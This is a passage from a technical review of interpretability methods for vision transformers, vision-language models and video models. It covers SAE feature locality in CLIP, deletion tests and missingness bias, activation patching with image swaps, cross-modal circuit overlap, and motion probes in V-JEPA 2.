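One example from Han and colleagues is a feature they call "despair". In an image with spilled pills, it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but the scores pointed to the pills. They report that the feature is active only when the pills appear with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the patch of floor could not have named the feature.

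They tested the scores by starting with a blank image, adding patches in order of score, and measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. This order restored it faster than adding patches by how active the feature had been on them. The advantage held across layers, and AttnLRP did better than three other ways of computing the scores.

This test is some evidence that the patches cause the activation. But an image with most of its patches missing is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, and the test uses an easy baseline. Scoring each patch separately also can't capture a condition such as "pills and a frown". Establishing that requires adding and removing the two together.

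For each layer, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features by hand and flagged those whose strongest patches did not match the patches with the highest AttnLRP scores. Such non-local features were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active on the class token. They were most common at layer 22 of 24, at about 14 per cent, though with a sample of 100 the true share could easily be between 8 and 22 per cent. Han and colleagues concede that the labelling is subjective. Errors in the AttnLRP scores could also make a local feature look non-local, or the reverse.

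So the usual way of naming features may point to the right part of the picture in most cases, even late in the network. The features it fails on seem to be the more abstract ones, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

### Shifting the crop by one patch

Ro and colleagues measure something related without tracing anything back. They enlarge an image to one patch wider and taller than the model's input, then cut one crop from the top left and another from the bottom right. For CLIP-B/16, the enlarged image is 240 × 240 pixels and each crop is 224 × 224. The crops share a 13 × 13 grid of patches with identical pixels. Only the positions of these patches and a thin strip of surroundings differ between the crops.

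For each feature, Ro and colleagues take the five images on which it is most active and record its activation on the shared patches in both crops. They scale each crop's activation map to sum to one, then compute the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the minimum amount of activation, weighted by how far it moves, needed to turn one map into the other. The feature's score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, averaged over the five images.

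Suppose a feature is active on a single patch, and in the second crop it is active three columns and four rows away from the same spot in the picture. Dividing the distance of 5 patches by the diagonal of 13 × √2 ≈ 18.4 gives a score of 0.27. A shift of two columns would give 0.11. Ro and colleagues call a feature of CLIP-B/16 local if its score is at most 0.14 and global otherwise. They chose this threshold from a histogram with one large peak at low scores and smaller peaks at higher scores.

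By this measure, 29 per cent of features are global in CLIP-B/16, 15 per cent in CLIP-L/14 and 32 per cent in the 336-pixel version of CLIP-L/14. The figure for CLIP-L/14 is close to Han and colleagues' 14 per cent, but the two methods define non-local features differently, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Global features activate mainly on high-norm tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation as a group is 83 on high-norm tokens and under 2 on the others. High-norm tokens often appear at different patches after the shift, and the global features then activate at those patches.

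The score measures how stable a feature's location is, which can differ from how much of the image the feature depends on. A feature for "indoor scene" that was equally active on every patch in both crops would score zero and count as local. A feature like "despair" might also count as local if it stayed on the same patch of floor.

To find out what the two groups contribute, Ro and colleagues subtracted one group at a time from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what remained. They tested classification on ImageNet, segmentation on ADE20K and the estimation of distances in indoor scenes. For the last test, lower values are better:

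| Model | Test | Original | Without local features | Without global features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Classification | 74.8% | 64.9% | 75.5% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Segmentation | 25.9 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Depth error | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | Classification | 80.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | Segmentation | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.0 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 pixels | Depth error | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

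Segmentation gets much worse when the local features are removed but barely changes when the global ones are. The same happens in DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2. This fits Ro and colleagues' interpretation, but on ordinary tokens in CLIP-B/16, the local group's activation is about 19 times the global group's, so removing it eliminates most of the SAE's feature activation there. Removing an equally active random set of features would show how much of the damage is due to locality.

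Removing global features slightly improved classification in all three CLIP models, though it should have made classification worse if those features hold information about the whole image. Ro and colleagues suggest that the remaining features are easier for a linear probe to use. They trained new probes each time, so the experiment measures what a classifier can extract from the patch tokens. CLIP's own output comes from the class token and may depend on the features differently.

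### The same problem in text

A feature in a language model can also be active on a token that didn't cause it. This is to be expected, since commas can hold the sentiment of the preceding clause. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, regardless of the current word.

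Other features stay active over long stretches and seem to represent whatever the text is about at that point. These often come in pairs with opposite directions. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested such pairs by pushing the hidden states towards one feature or the other and letting the model continue the text. They then used a second language model to compare the continuation with examples of each feature. For the pairs that worked best, the comparison was inconclusive in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. A fixed name for such a feature would be wrong most of the time. These features may still have a general meaning too abstract for anyone to have recognised.

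These are the most frequently active features, so the results don't show how common the problem is among the rest, but they do matter for comparing densities. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the hidden states and trained a new SAE, it learned far fewer dense features, so frequent activity can reflect something real in the model. In Li's SAE for layer 6 of DINOv2, the average feature is active on 9 per cent of tokens, close to the level that counts as dense in text.

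The cause of a feature's activation is easier to find in text than in images, for two reasons. The causal mask rules out all later tokens. Researchers also usually look at a text feature together with the surrounding words, while a cropped image patch leaves out most of the places where the cause could be. Han and colleagues expect their method to be useful for language models but have not tried it on them.

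### Do two dictionaries agree?

Comparing a feature from images with one from text assumes that each reflects its model rather than one training run of the SAE. Li tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP by training several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points, then pairing features across the SAEs by how similar their directions were. He removed each feature in a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

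Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches are far better than chance. But in the worst setting, nearly nine in ten features had no partner with the same effect, even though both SAEs were trained on the same model and the same photographs. An image feature may therefore lack a counterpart in a text SAE for reasons unrelated to images.

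### One dictionary for both

One way around this is to train a single SAE on both kinds of input. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) does this for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using COCO photographs and their captions. These models produce one vector for a whole image and one for a whole caption, so the results apply to images and sentences, not directly to patches or subwords.

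Most features belong to one modality. For each feature, Papadimitriou and colleagues divided its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. The values cluster near 1 (images only) and 0 (captions only), and the pattern is clearer among the most active features. The features are partly reproducible. Five SAEs trained on SigLIP2 had an average similarity of only 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active, which account for about 99 per cent of the total activation.

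A feature can be active in only one modality even though its direction barely distinguishes images from text. Suppose that photographs of surfboards score 0.6 on some direction, captions about surfboards score 0.4, and the SAE keeps only scores above 0.5. The feature will be active only for photographs, although the direction carries much the same information in both cases. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features whose directions are poor at distinguishing images from captions. The finding that most features are active in one modality therefore depends on the SAE's threshold as well as on the model.

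To find links across modalities, they defined a bridge score for every pair of features *i* and *j*:

*B*ᵢⱼ = (average of *z*ᵢ on the image × *z*ⱼ on its caption) × (cosine similarity of the two directions)

If an image feature for surfboards and a caption feature for surfing are both active at 0.5 on 2 per cent of the matching pairs, the average product of their activations is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. Multiplying this by a cosine similarity of 0.3 between their directions gives a bridge score of 0.0015. If the directions were at right angles, the score would be zero however often the features occurred together.

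Because of the second factor, a high score requires more than co-occurrence, but this factor isn't an independent check. Contrastive training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together, so things that often appear together in the training data may have similar directions. For this reason alone, an image feature for beaches could get a high bridge score with the caption feature for surfing. The score is also biased towards features that are active often. Comparing it with the score for randomly paired images and captions would correct for that, but one would still have to change a feature to find out whether the model uses the link.

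### Reusing a text dictionary for images

Kravets and colleagues applied SAEs trained only on text to the visual tokens in a vision-language model. They trained only the projection, and added the SAEs' squared reconstruction error on visual tokens at selected layers to the usual loss. This pushes visual tokens towards combinations of text features, which already have descriptions on Neuronpedia.

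Without the added loss, the text SAEs reconstructed visual tokens badly in the early layers of two Gemma 2 models, and many features were active at once. Reconstruction quality and the number of active features did not approach their values for text until the last layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B they never did. With the added loss, visual tokens matched text tokens on both measures from the first layer in all three models.

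The descriptions also fitted the images better. Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features at each layer and asked a language model whether at least one of their descriptions matched something visible. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma 2 2B as the language model, the share of matches roughly tripled. This test doesn't measure position, so they also checked whether the token where an object's feature was most active lay inside the object's box.

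Finally, they edited the tokens inside the box. To remove a cat from the model's description of a picture, they subtracted the text SAE's direction for "cat", and to replace it they added the direction for another object. A language model gave each of 100 new descriptions a score of 0 for failure, 1 for success with invented details, or 2 for success without them. The table shows the average scores when the projection was trained without and with the added loss:

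| Vision encoder | Strongest token on the object | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93% | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 70% | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| CLIP | 20% | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |

In the DINOv2 result, a direction learned entirely from text changed what the model reported about one part of a picture, which is more than co-occurrence. Adding the "dog" direction anywhere might simply make the model more likely to write the word. But Kravets and colleagues compared their edits with steering the text tokens alone and concluded that the effect comes from the visual tokens.

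With CLIP, the edits worked no better after the special training than before. They changed only the tokens inside the object's box, but in CLIP, information about the object is often elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't show that CLIP's visual tokens lack features in common with text.

The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary vision-language models. Without the added loss, the same edits to DINOv2's tokens almost always failed, so the shared features in this experiment result largely from the training that Kravets and colleagues introduced.

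## How can patches and words be removed or swapped to test what a model uses?

A visual token may decode to "dog" or activate a "dog" feature without affecting the model's answer. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. They can remove patches or words from the input, or replace hidden states with those from another input. Both methods can have side effects, which differ between patches and words.

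### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test that Su and Luo used on attention maps removes patches in order of importance and measures how quickly performance falls. The insertion test that Han and colleagues used on SAE features starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order. The usual score for either test is the area under the curve, which is roughly the model's average confidence over all steps. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

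Suppose a deletion test removes a picture's four patches one at a time, from most to least important according to a map. With one map, the model's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the five values average 0.32. With another map, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.56. The first map is better because its average is lower, meaning that confidence fell sooner.

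Both tests depend on what replaces a removed patch. Convolutional networks, an older type of image model that slides small filters across the picture, need a complete rectangle of pixels, so researchers usually paint the removed part black or blur it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that a black square is itself a visible pattern, and they call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

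A ViT can also drop the chosen tokens after adding the position vectors and process only the rest. The remaining patches keep their own position vectors, and no token represents a black square.

Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the corresponding tokens for a small ViT. With half the patches blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With only a quarter blacked out, most of its predictions already had little to do with the picture. The ViT's predictions usually stayed the same or changed to a related class.

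This bias can make a faithfulness test useless. Jain and colleagues ran a deletion test on ResNet-50 and a ViT, using four importance maps for each: the model's own, one from a second model with the same architecture, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, deletions based on all four maps changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the ViT, the model's own map clearly did best. Training ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out made the test work on that model too, while similar training with dropped tokens hardly changed the ViT's results.

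This comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, kept the model the same, a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, and removed patches in four ways. One was attention masking, which prevents all other tokens from drawing on a patch and so has much the same effect as dropping it. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient rollout is attention rollout with gradients for a chosen class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM:

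| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

The best map beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. The "black" value was far outside the range of the scans, so a few black patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were.

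Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their evidence for this is weaker, at least for the top two methods, whose confidence intervals overlap in every column. The study tested only one model, with an accuracy of 57 per cent, on 116 scans.

Comparing maps for a chosen class with maps that ignore the class can also mislead. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 for a chosen class (lower is better). Averaging its maps over all classes raised the score to 0.475, which is worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413. So rollout may score poorly in such tests partly because its maps aren't specific to the class being explained.

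### Removing one patch at a time

Dropping tokens also lets researchers test patches individually. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use it to find models that rely on irrelevant cues such as watermarks. They run a ViT on all 196 patches, then once without each patch *k*, and compute its influence:

*Δ*ₖ = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch *k*

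They then divide the average influence of the patches outside the object's box by the average inside it, and do the same with the largest values. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

The two ratios can disagree. Suppose a dog covers 20 patches with an average influence of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.10. Removing one patch with a watermark lowers confidence by 0.30, and the other 175 patches have no influence. The ratio of maxima is 3, but the ratio of averages is only 0.03, because the average outside the dog includes the 175 patches with no influence.

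Removing a patch before the first layer avoids a problem with maps of hidden states, because other tokens have not yet absorbed the patch's content. But testing patches one by one misses redundancy. If two patches each show enough of the watermark, removing only one may change nothing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interactions between patches.

They found that the training method had a substantial effect on how far models with the same architecture relied on spurious cues.

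### Removing a word

Words are easy to remove from a sentence in practice, as Jain and colleagues note, but removing a word may not fairly test how the model uses it. Removing "not" from "The dog did not bark" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. If "dog" is removed instead, the sentence becomes ungrammatical, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone. Deleting a word also moves every later word up one position. Attention masking can preserve the original positions, but it doesn't repair the grammar.

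Patches also tend to be more redundant than words. Neighbouring patches of fur look much alike, so a model can easily do without one of them, but nothing else in the sentence repeats the information in "not". The larger effect of deleting one word than one patch is therefore weak evidence about how the model treats the two kinds of token.

### Activation patching, step by step

Removal tests show which parts of the input matter, while activation patching helps locate where in the network their influence passes. ICLR Blogposts' *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of such methods, describes five steps. Here they are for the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of":

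1. Run the model on both prompts and save the hidden states. The Paris prompt is the clean input and the Rome prompt is the corrupted one.
2. Choose a hidden state, such as the one at the city's position after layer 10.
3. Start a new run on the Rome prompt and overwrite that state with the one from the Paris prompt.
4. Let the remaining layers finish.
5. Compare the output with those of the first two runs.

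The usual measure is the difference between the scores (logits) of the two answers, here "France" minus "Italy". Suppose it is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. Patching this one state has then restored 4 of the 8 points lost to the corruption, or half.

Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the original state was necessary. If the model holds the same information in two places, noising one of them may have no effect.

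The swap works because "Paris" and "Rome" are each one token in most tokenisers. If the second city had two tokens, all the later words would shift by one position, and copying states position by position would put one word's state in another word's place. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) therefore uses 145 pairs of factual prompts in which both prompts have the same number of tokens but different answers.

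An older method adds random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This requires no second prompt, but the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any word the model has ever received. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zhang and Nanda found that noise can produce illusory results and recommended swapping words instead, which keeps the input normal.

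### An image has no one-token substitute

Replacing a puppy with a goat in an image changes dozens of patches. The animals have different outlines, so some patches change from fur to grass or the reverse. In a vision-language model, the vision encoder can then spread the change to visual tokens across the image.

Many studies therefore corrupt the whole image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaces the hidden states of image tokens, text tokens or both with averages.

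*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether the type of corruption matters. It gives Qwen3-VL-4B a corrupted image but restores the text tokens' hidden states from the clean run at every layer. The model then answers about 95 to 97 per cent of questions about relations and locations correctly, whether the image is noise, black or white. On recognition questions, it scores 81.9 per cent with noise and 91.7 per cent with a black or white image. The paper calls recovery robust to the choice of corruption, but a ten-point gap could easily change a conclusion about recognition.

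Golovanevsky and colleagues instead use pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass, or a happy or an angry face. The model answers a question with two answer options. To corrupt the text, the team replaces both options with wrong ones that have the same number of tokens.

Some researchers copy hidden states from one run to another at the words of the question, such as "puppy", which occupy the same positions in both runs. This avoids matching the patches of a puppy in one image with those of a goat in the other. The method shows how text positions take up information from the image, but it reveals little about what happens at the image positions.

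The type of corruption clearly affected the results for BLIP, a model whose text tokens draw on a separate set of image vectors. With noise, only the last MLP layer seemed important, whereas with matched pairs, the middle layers did. An earlier study of BLIP by Palit and colleagues, summarised in ICLR Blogposts, had used noise and found that the image's influence was mainly in late layers.

Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the matched pairs partly because their results resemble those from word swaps. That reasoning assumes that models process images and words in similar layers, which is partly what such experiments are meant to test. Their check with an image generator is better evidence. The generator repainted one element of a picture, and the results closely resembled those from the natural pairs, so accidental differences in background probably do not explain the natural pairs' results.

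They also infer that BLIP relies more on the image than on the text, because individual attention heads had effects of up to 20 per cent for image swaps and 6 per cent for text swaps. But image and text swaps have no common unit of size, and changing a puppy into a goat may be a bigger change than replacing two answer options.

Changing a single property of an object in an image may be the closest equivalent to the Paris–Rome swap. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman describes a collection of such edits, including a banana recoloured purple. The banana keeps its shape and position, so each patch in the edited image corresponds to the same patch in the original, but many patches still change at once.

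*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) leaves the image intact and changes only the prompt. The image shows an object in an unusual colour, and depending on the prompt, the model should give either that colour or the object's usual one. This reveals which components determine whether the model answers from the image or from its prior knowledge, but not how it recognises the colour in the image.

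### The same task in words and in pictures

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used patching to compare the circuits for five tasks that a model can solve from either text or an image:

- Counting the objects of one type in a list of words or a picture.
- Solving a calculation given as text or shown in an image.
- Naming the colour of an object from its place in a row.
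- Recalling a fact about a person or landmark from a name or a photograph.
- Judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

The models tested were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each prompt has three parts. The data positions hold the text or image to be examined, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the answer begins.

A component was an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one position. For each prompt, the team chose another prompt for the same task with a different answer. They used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a component took its value from that other prompt. The circuit was the smallest set of components with the largest estimated effects that preserved over 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other components took their values from the other prompt.

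To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either, then corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes. They also swapped parts of the circuits. For example, they ran the text task with the text circuit's components at the query positions replaced by those from the image circuit. A swap changes only which components stay intact and moves no hidden states between the tasks.

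| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Effect of exchanging the components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0% | No better than random components |
| Query | 12% | Little loss |
| Generation | 38% | Little loss |

### Does low overlap mean different mechanisms?

At the query and generation positions, the text components work almost as well on the image task as the image components do, and the reverse also holds, even though the two sets have few components in common. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components perform similar functions at these positions.

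The overlap scores also look lower than one might expect, because the shared components are divided by all the different components in the two circuits. If two circuits have 100 components each and share 55, they contain 145 different components in total, so the score before correction is 55/145, or 38 per cent. A score of 12 per cent corresponds to sharing about 21 components out of 100.

Unequal circuit sizes lower the score further. If a text circuit of 200 components lay entirely inside an image circuit of 800, the score would be 25 per cent. The image circuits were often much larger than the text circuits. In Qwen2-VL, the text circuit for recalling facts contained 2 per cent of the model's components, and the image circuit contained 8 per cent. The correction for chance doesn't remove this limit. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two circuits found for the same text task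 from different sets of prompts.

Part of the mismatch at the data positions could come from the method. No single word corresponds to a single patch, so the team could compare only which heads and neurons occurred, not where. Image swaps can also change more of the input, because two pictures can differ in almost every patch, while two texts built from the same template share many tokens. The importance score is proportional to how much a component's value differs between the two prompts, so a swap that changes more of the input can make more components look important.

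The failed exchange is stronger evidence that the models process image data and text data with different components. Nikankin and colleagues let each exchanged component act at all data positions, which should have made success easier, yet the result was no better than with random components. The models may seem to use different components because they still have to assemble words from subwords, whereas visual tokens have already passed through an encoder. The result doesn't show that the model counts objects in a picture differently from words in a list. Comparing a list with a paragraph that contains the same objects would show how much a change of format within text lowers the overlap in components.

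### Copying late image states into early layers

Nikankin and colleagues also found that, in later layers, hidden states at image positions become more similar to those of the matching text. By then, the question's tokens have already taken information from the image. To make the later states available sooner, the team ran the model once, saved the hidden states at the image positions from a late layer, and put them into an earlier layer in a second run. This is called back-patching.

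Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about a third of the gap to text. One of the 15 combinations of model and task, Pixtral on sentiment, gained 17.8 points and accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. The team tried many pairs of layers for each combination and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the gains. The sentiment task had only 245 images, so a gain of two points means about five more correct answers.

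A larger test, on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, supports the effect. The three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points, again using the best layers for each.

Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, because the copied states pass through some layers twice. To control for this, the team also back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller than for the image versions in about 79 per cent of cases. This supports their explanation that similarity to text helps. But the models had little room to improve on many of the text versions, which they already answered almost perfectly. Two of the three models had 99 per cent accuracy on the text version of arithmetic.

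Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, copied states in the opposite direction, from early layers into late ones. They tested PaliGemma 2, a 10-billion-parameter VLM with 42 layers, on 82 images, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit, which was about 12.8 without patching:

| States copied into layers 38–41 | Image positions | Text positions |
|---|---|---|
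| From layers 2–6 | +3.51 | −16.70 |
| From layers 18–22 | +3.59 | −0.21 |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that visual tokens hardly change as they pass through the language model, but text tokens need all of its layers. The second row contradicts the claim about text, because states from the middle of the network work almost as well as the originals.

The comparison between image and text positions is also unfair. Patching the text positions replaces the state at the last token, which the model uses to produce its answer. Overwriting that state in the final layers with one from layers 2 to 6 makes the model answer from a barely processed state. The image positions have no such direct link to the output. If PaliGemma 2, like Qwen3-VL-8B, needs little from them in its late layers, replacing their states would do little damage, however much those states had changed. The correct answer's logit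 did rise, so the late layers still use these positions to some extent.

They also measured the cosine similarity between a visual token's states in successive layers of the smaller PaliGemma-3B, and found that it stays above about 0.9. Even a similarity of 0.91 corresponds to a turn of about 24 degrees, so four such turns in the same direction would leave the token's state at roughly a right angle to where it began.

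The two studies' patching results are therefore compatible. Late image states can help when patched into early layers because the question tokens have not yet taken information from the image positions. Early image states can do little harm when patched into late layers because most of that information has already been transferred. A simple check would be to patch in late-layer states from a different picture. If the answer barely changed, the late-layer result would show that the model no longer needs the image positions, rather than that their contents stay the same across layers.

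## What changes when the input is video?

A ten-second clip has hundreds of frames, and most look almost the same as the one before. Designers of video models therefore must decide which frames to use and how to divide them into tokens. Both decisions limit what an interpretability method can find.

### Frames and tubelets

Some models treat a video as a series of still images. The software picks frames from the video, and the model cuts each one into patches. If an image encoder such as DINOv2 processes the frames one at a time, a patch token can contain information only from its own frame. Any comparison between frames has to happen later, for example in a language model.

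Other models cut the clip into tubelets, blocks that extend over several frames. With tubelets of 2 frames × 16 × 16 pixels, 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels give

(32/2) × (224/16) × (224/16) = 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 tokens

Cutting every frame into patches separately would give 6,272 tokens, twice as many as cutting the video into tubelets. The model multiplies each tubelet's pixel values, here 1,536 numbers, by a learned matrix, as it does with a patch.

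A tubelet's two frames share one position, so if a ball moves to the right between them, the movement can appear only in the token's vector. Whether it does depends on the learned matrix that produces the vector. If the matrix gave both frames the same weights, swapping the frames would not change the vector, so the vector could not show which way the ball moved, whereas if the matrix subtracted one frame from the other, swapping them would change it.

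The ball moves 8 pixels from one tubelet to the next, so it reaches a new column of the grid every second time step. Over the whole clip it moves 124 pixels, or almost eight columns. The hidden states at one grid position therefore represent the ball at some times and the background at others, so a researcher has to switch positions to follow the ball.

### Eight frames in a language model

A vision-language model also needs a way to represent the order of the frames. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) studied a version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B that they had fine-tuned on video. The model uses 8 frames per video and turns each into 12 × 12 = 144 visual tokens. The input sequence contains the frames' tokens in order, followed by the question. It encodes time only through position in this sequence. A token's right-hand neighbour is one position later, and the token for the same square in the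 next frame is 144 positions later. The causal mask lets tokens in later frames attend to those in earlier frames, but not the reverse.

This sequence doesn't record how much time passes between frames. A 4-second video and a 4-minute video both produce 1,152 visual tokens, even though evenly spaced frames are about half a second apart in the first and half a minute apart in the second.

An attention map over these tokens has 1,152 cells. At 24 frames per second, a ten-second clip has 240 frames, and the model receives only 8 of them. If a ball bounces between two of those 8 frames, the map can highlight only the moments before and after the bounce. Merging tokens removes further detail. If a model averaged each square over four successive frames, the map would have one value per square for all four, and something visible in only one frame would make up a quarter of the average.

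### Concepts in space and time

Many actions can be recognised from a still image. Swimming, for example, can be recognised from the water. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which introduced a video encoder of that name, therefore distinguishes appearance tasks, which usually need only one frame, from motion tasks, which need several. To show that a model represents motion, a study has to change the motion while keeping appearance constant, for instance by playing the same clip backwards.

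An early study did not do this. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, searched four video transformers for concepts without using labels:

1. They ran a model on 30 videos and grouped neighbouring positions with similar attention keys into regions that extend over space and time. (They call these regions tubelets, but the regions are clusters of features, not input tokens.)
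2. They grouped similar regions from different videos into concepts.
3. They masked large random sets of concepts thousands of times and ranked each concept by its average effect on the output.

Researchers examined a version of VideoMAE, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a video, that had been trained to recognise actions. For "dropping something into something", the concept ranked most important covered the object until it was dropped, and then both the object and its container. They also used the ranking to find attention heads that the model could do without. On six classes of spilling and pouring, accuracy rose from 37.1 to 41.4 per cent when they removed the least important third of the heads.

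Kowal and colleagues also report 40 sets of matching concepts across all four models. The regions in a set overlapped by 17.1 per cent on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for all possible combinations. But they kept only sets with an overlap above 15 per cent, so the average was bound to exceed that figure. They would need to show how many sets pass that threshold by chance.

The method doesn't separate motion from appearance. A concept that follows an object through a video may depend only on the object's colour and shape in each frame. In each of two models, one of the three most important concepts covered the same area throughout the clip, so it represented position rather than movement.

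### Decoding video tokens into words

Kim and colleagues applied the logit lens to a 13-billion-parameter version of their model and counted how often video tokens decoded to words from the questions. Words for objects and their properties appeared in very early layers, and words for actions and time appeared from the middle layers on. The action and time words appeared mostly at positions that had not already decoded to an object. A map of where "push" decodes may therefore highlight the background rather than the hand that pushes.

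Word counts can't show that the model has detected motion, since a single frame of an open bag may be enough to suggest "open". Kim and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. In the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's layers, they prevented video tokens from attending to earlier frames. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent:

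| Task | Options | Accuracy without attention between frames |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between opposite actions | 2 | 75.9% |
| Say which action came first | 2 | 79.8% |
| Give the order of two scenes | 2 | 82.0% |
| Give an object's direction of movement | 4 | 55.2% |
| Count moving objects | 4 | 39.2% |

Videos of someone standing up and sitting down can contain nearly the same frames in opposite order, so the first task keeps appearance largely constant. The fall to 75.9 per cent suggests that the model uses comparisons between frames in its early layers. Some of the fall could come from lucky guesses, since any disturbance might change those answers. Lucky guesses are probably common, because the model answers only 51.5 per cent of the whole benchmark correctly. But the original LLaVA-NeXT, trained only on images, was mostly unaffected when the team blocked the same kind of attention a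 few layers at a time, which suggests that the effect is real.

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested objects rather than movement by replacing the video tokens inside an object's bounding box with an average visual token. In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing 354 object tokens on average reduced accuracy on open questions from 100 to 17.3 per cent, whereas replacing 900 random tokens reduced it only to 89.3 per cent. However, the team kept only questions that the model got wrong when the object was masked, which guaranteed much of the drop from replacing object tokens.

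Putting the embedding of the object's name, such as "towel", at the same positions then brought accuracy back up to 82.9 per cent. For a question such as "Which object…?", that name may be the answer. The experiment shows that the model can use a word in place of visual tokens, but not that it follows the object through time.

The two studies also differ on at which layers objects become readable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that object tokens rarely decode to the right word before the middle or late layers, while Kim and colleagues found words for objects much earlier. Their different measures may explain this. Kim and colleagues counted keywords over all video tokens and normalised the counts, so a few early matches can be visible in their curve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues required the object's name to rank first at the object's own positions.

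### Probing V-JEPA 2 for motion

V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the hidden representations of masked parts of a clip, rather than their pixels or a text description. As *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out, such a model has no built-in way to turn its representations into a form people can inspect. The logit lens doesn't work because the model has no vocabulary to decode into, so researchers train probes instead.

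Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, made 392 short clips of a ball rolling across a floor in eight directions and at seven speeds, with seven starting points for each combination. The ball always looks the same, so its appearance can't reveal its direction. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network.

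They found a likely reason by probing single tokens. In the early layers, information about the ball's direction is spread across tokens, and no single token has enough of it to determine the direction. Between layers 7 and 8 of the large model, direction becomes readable from individual tokens across the frame. After that point, a map of where the model represents the ball's direction no longer shows where the ball is.

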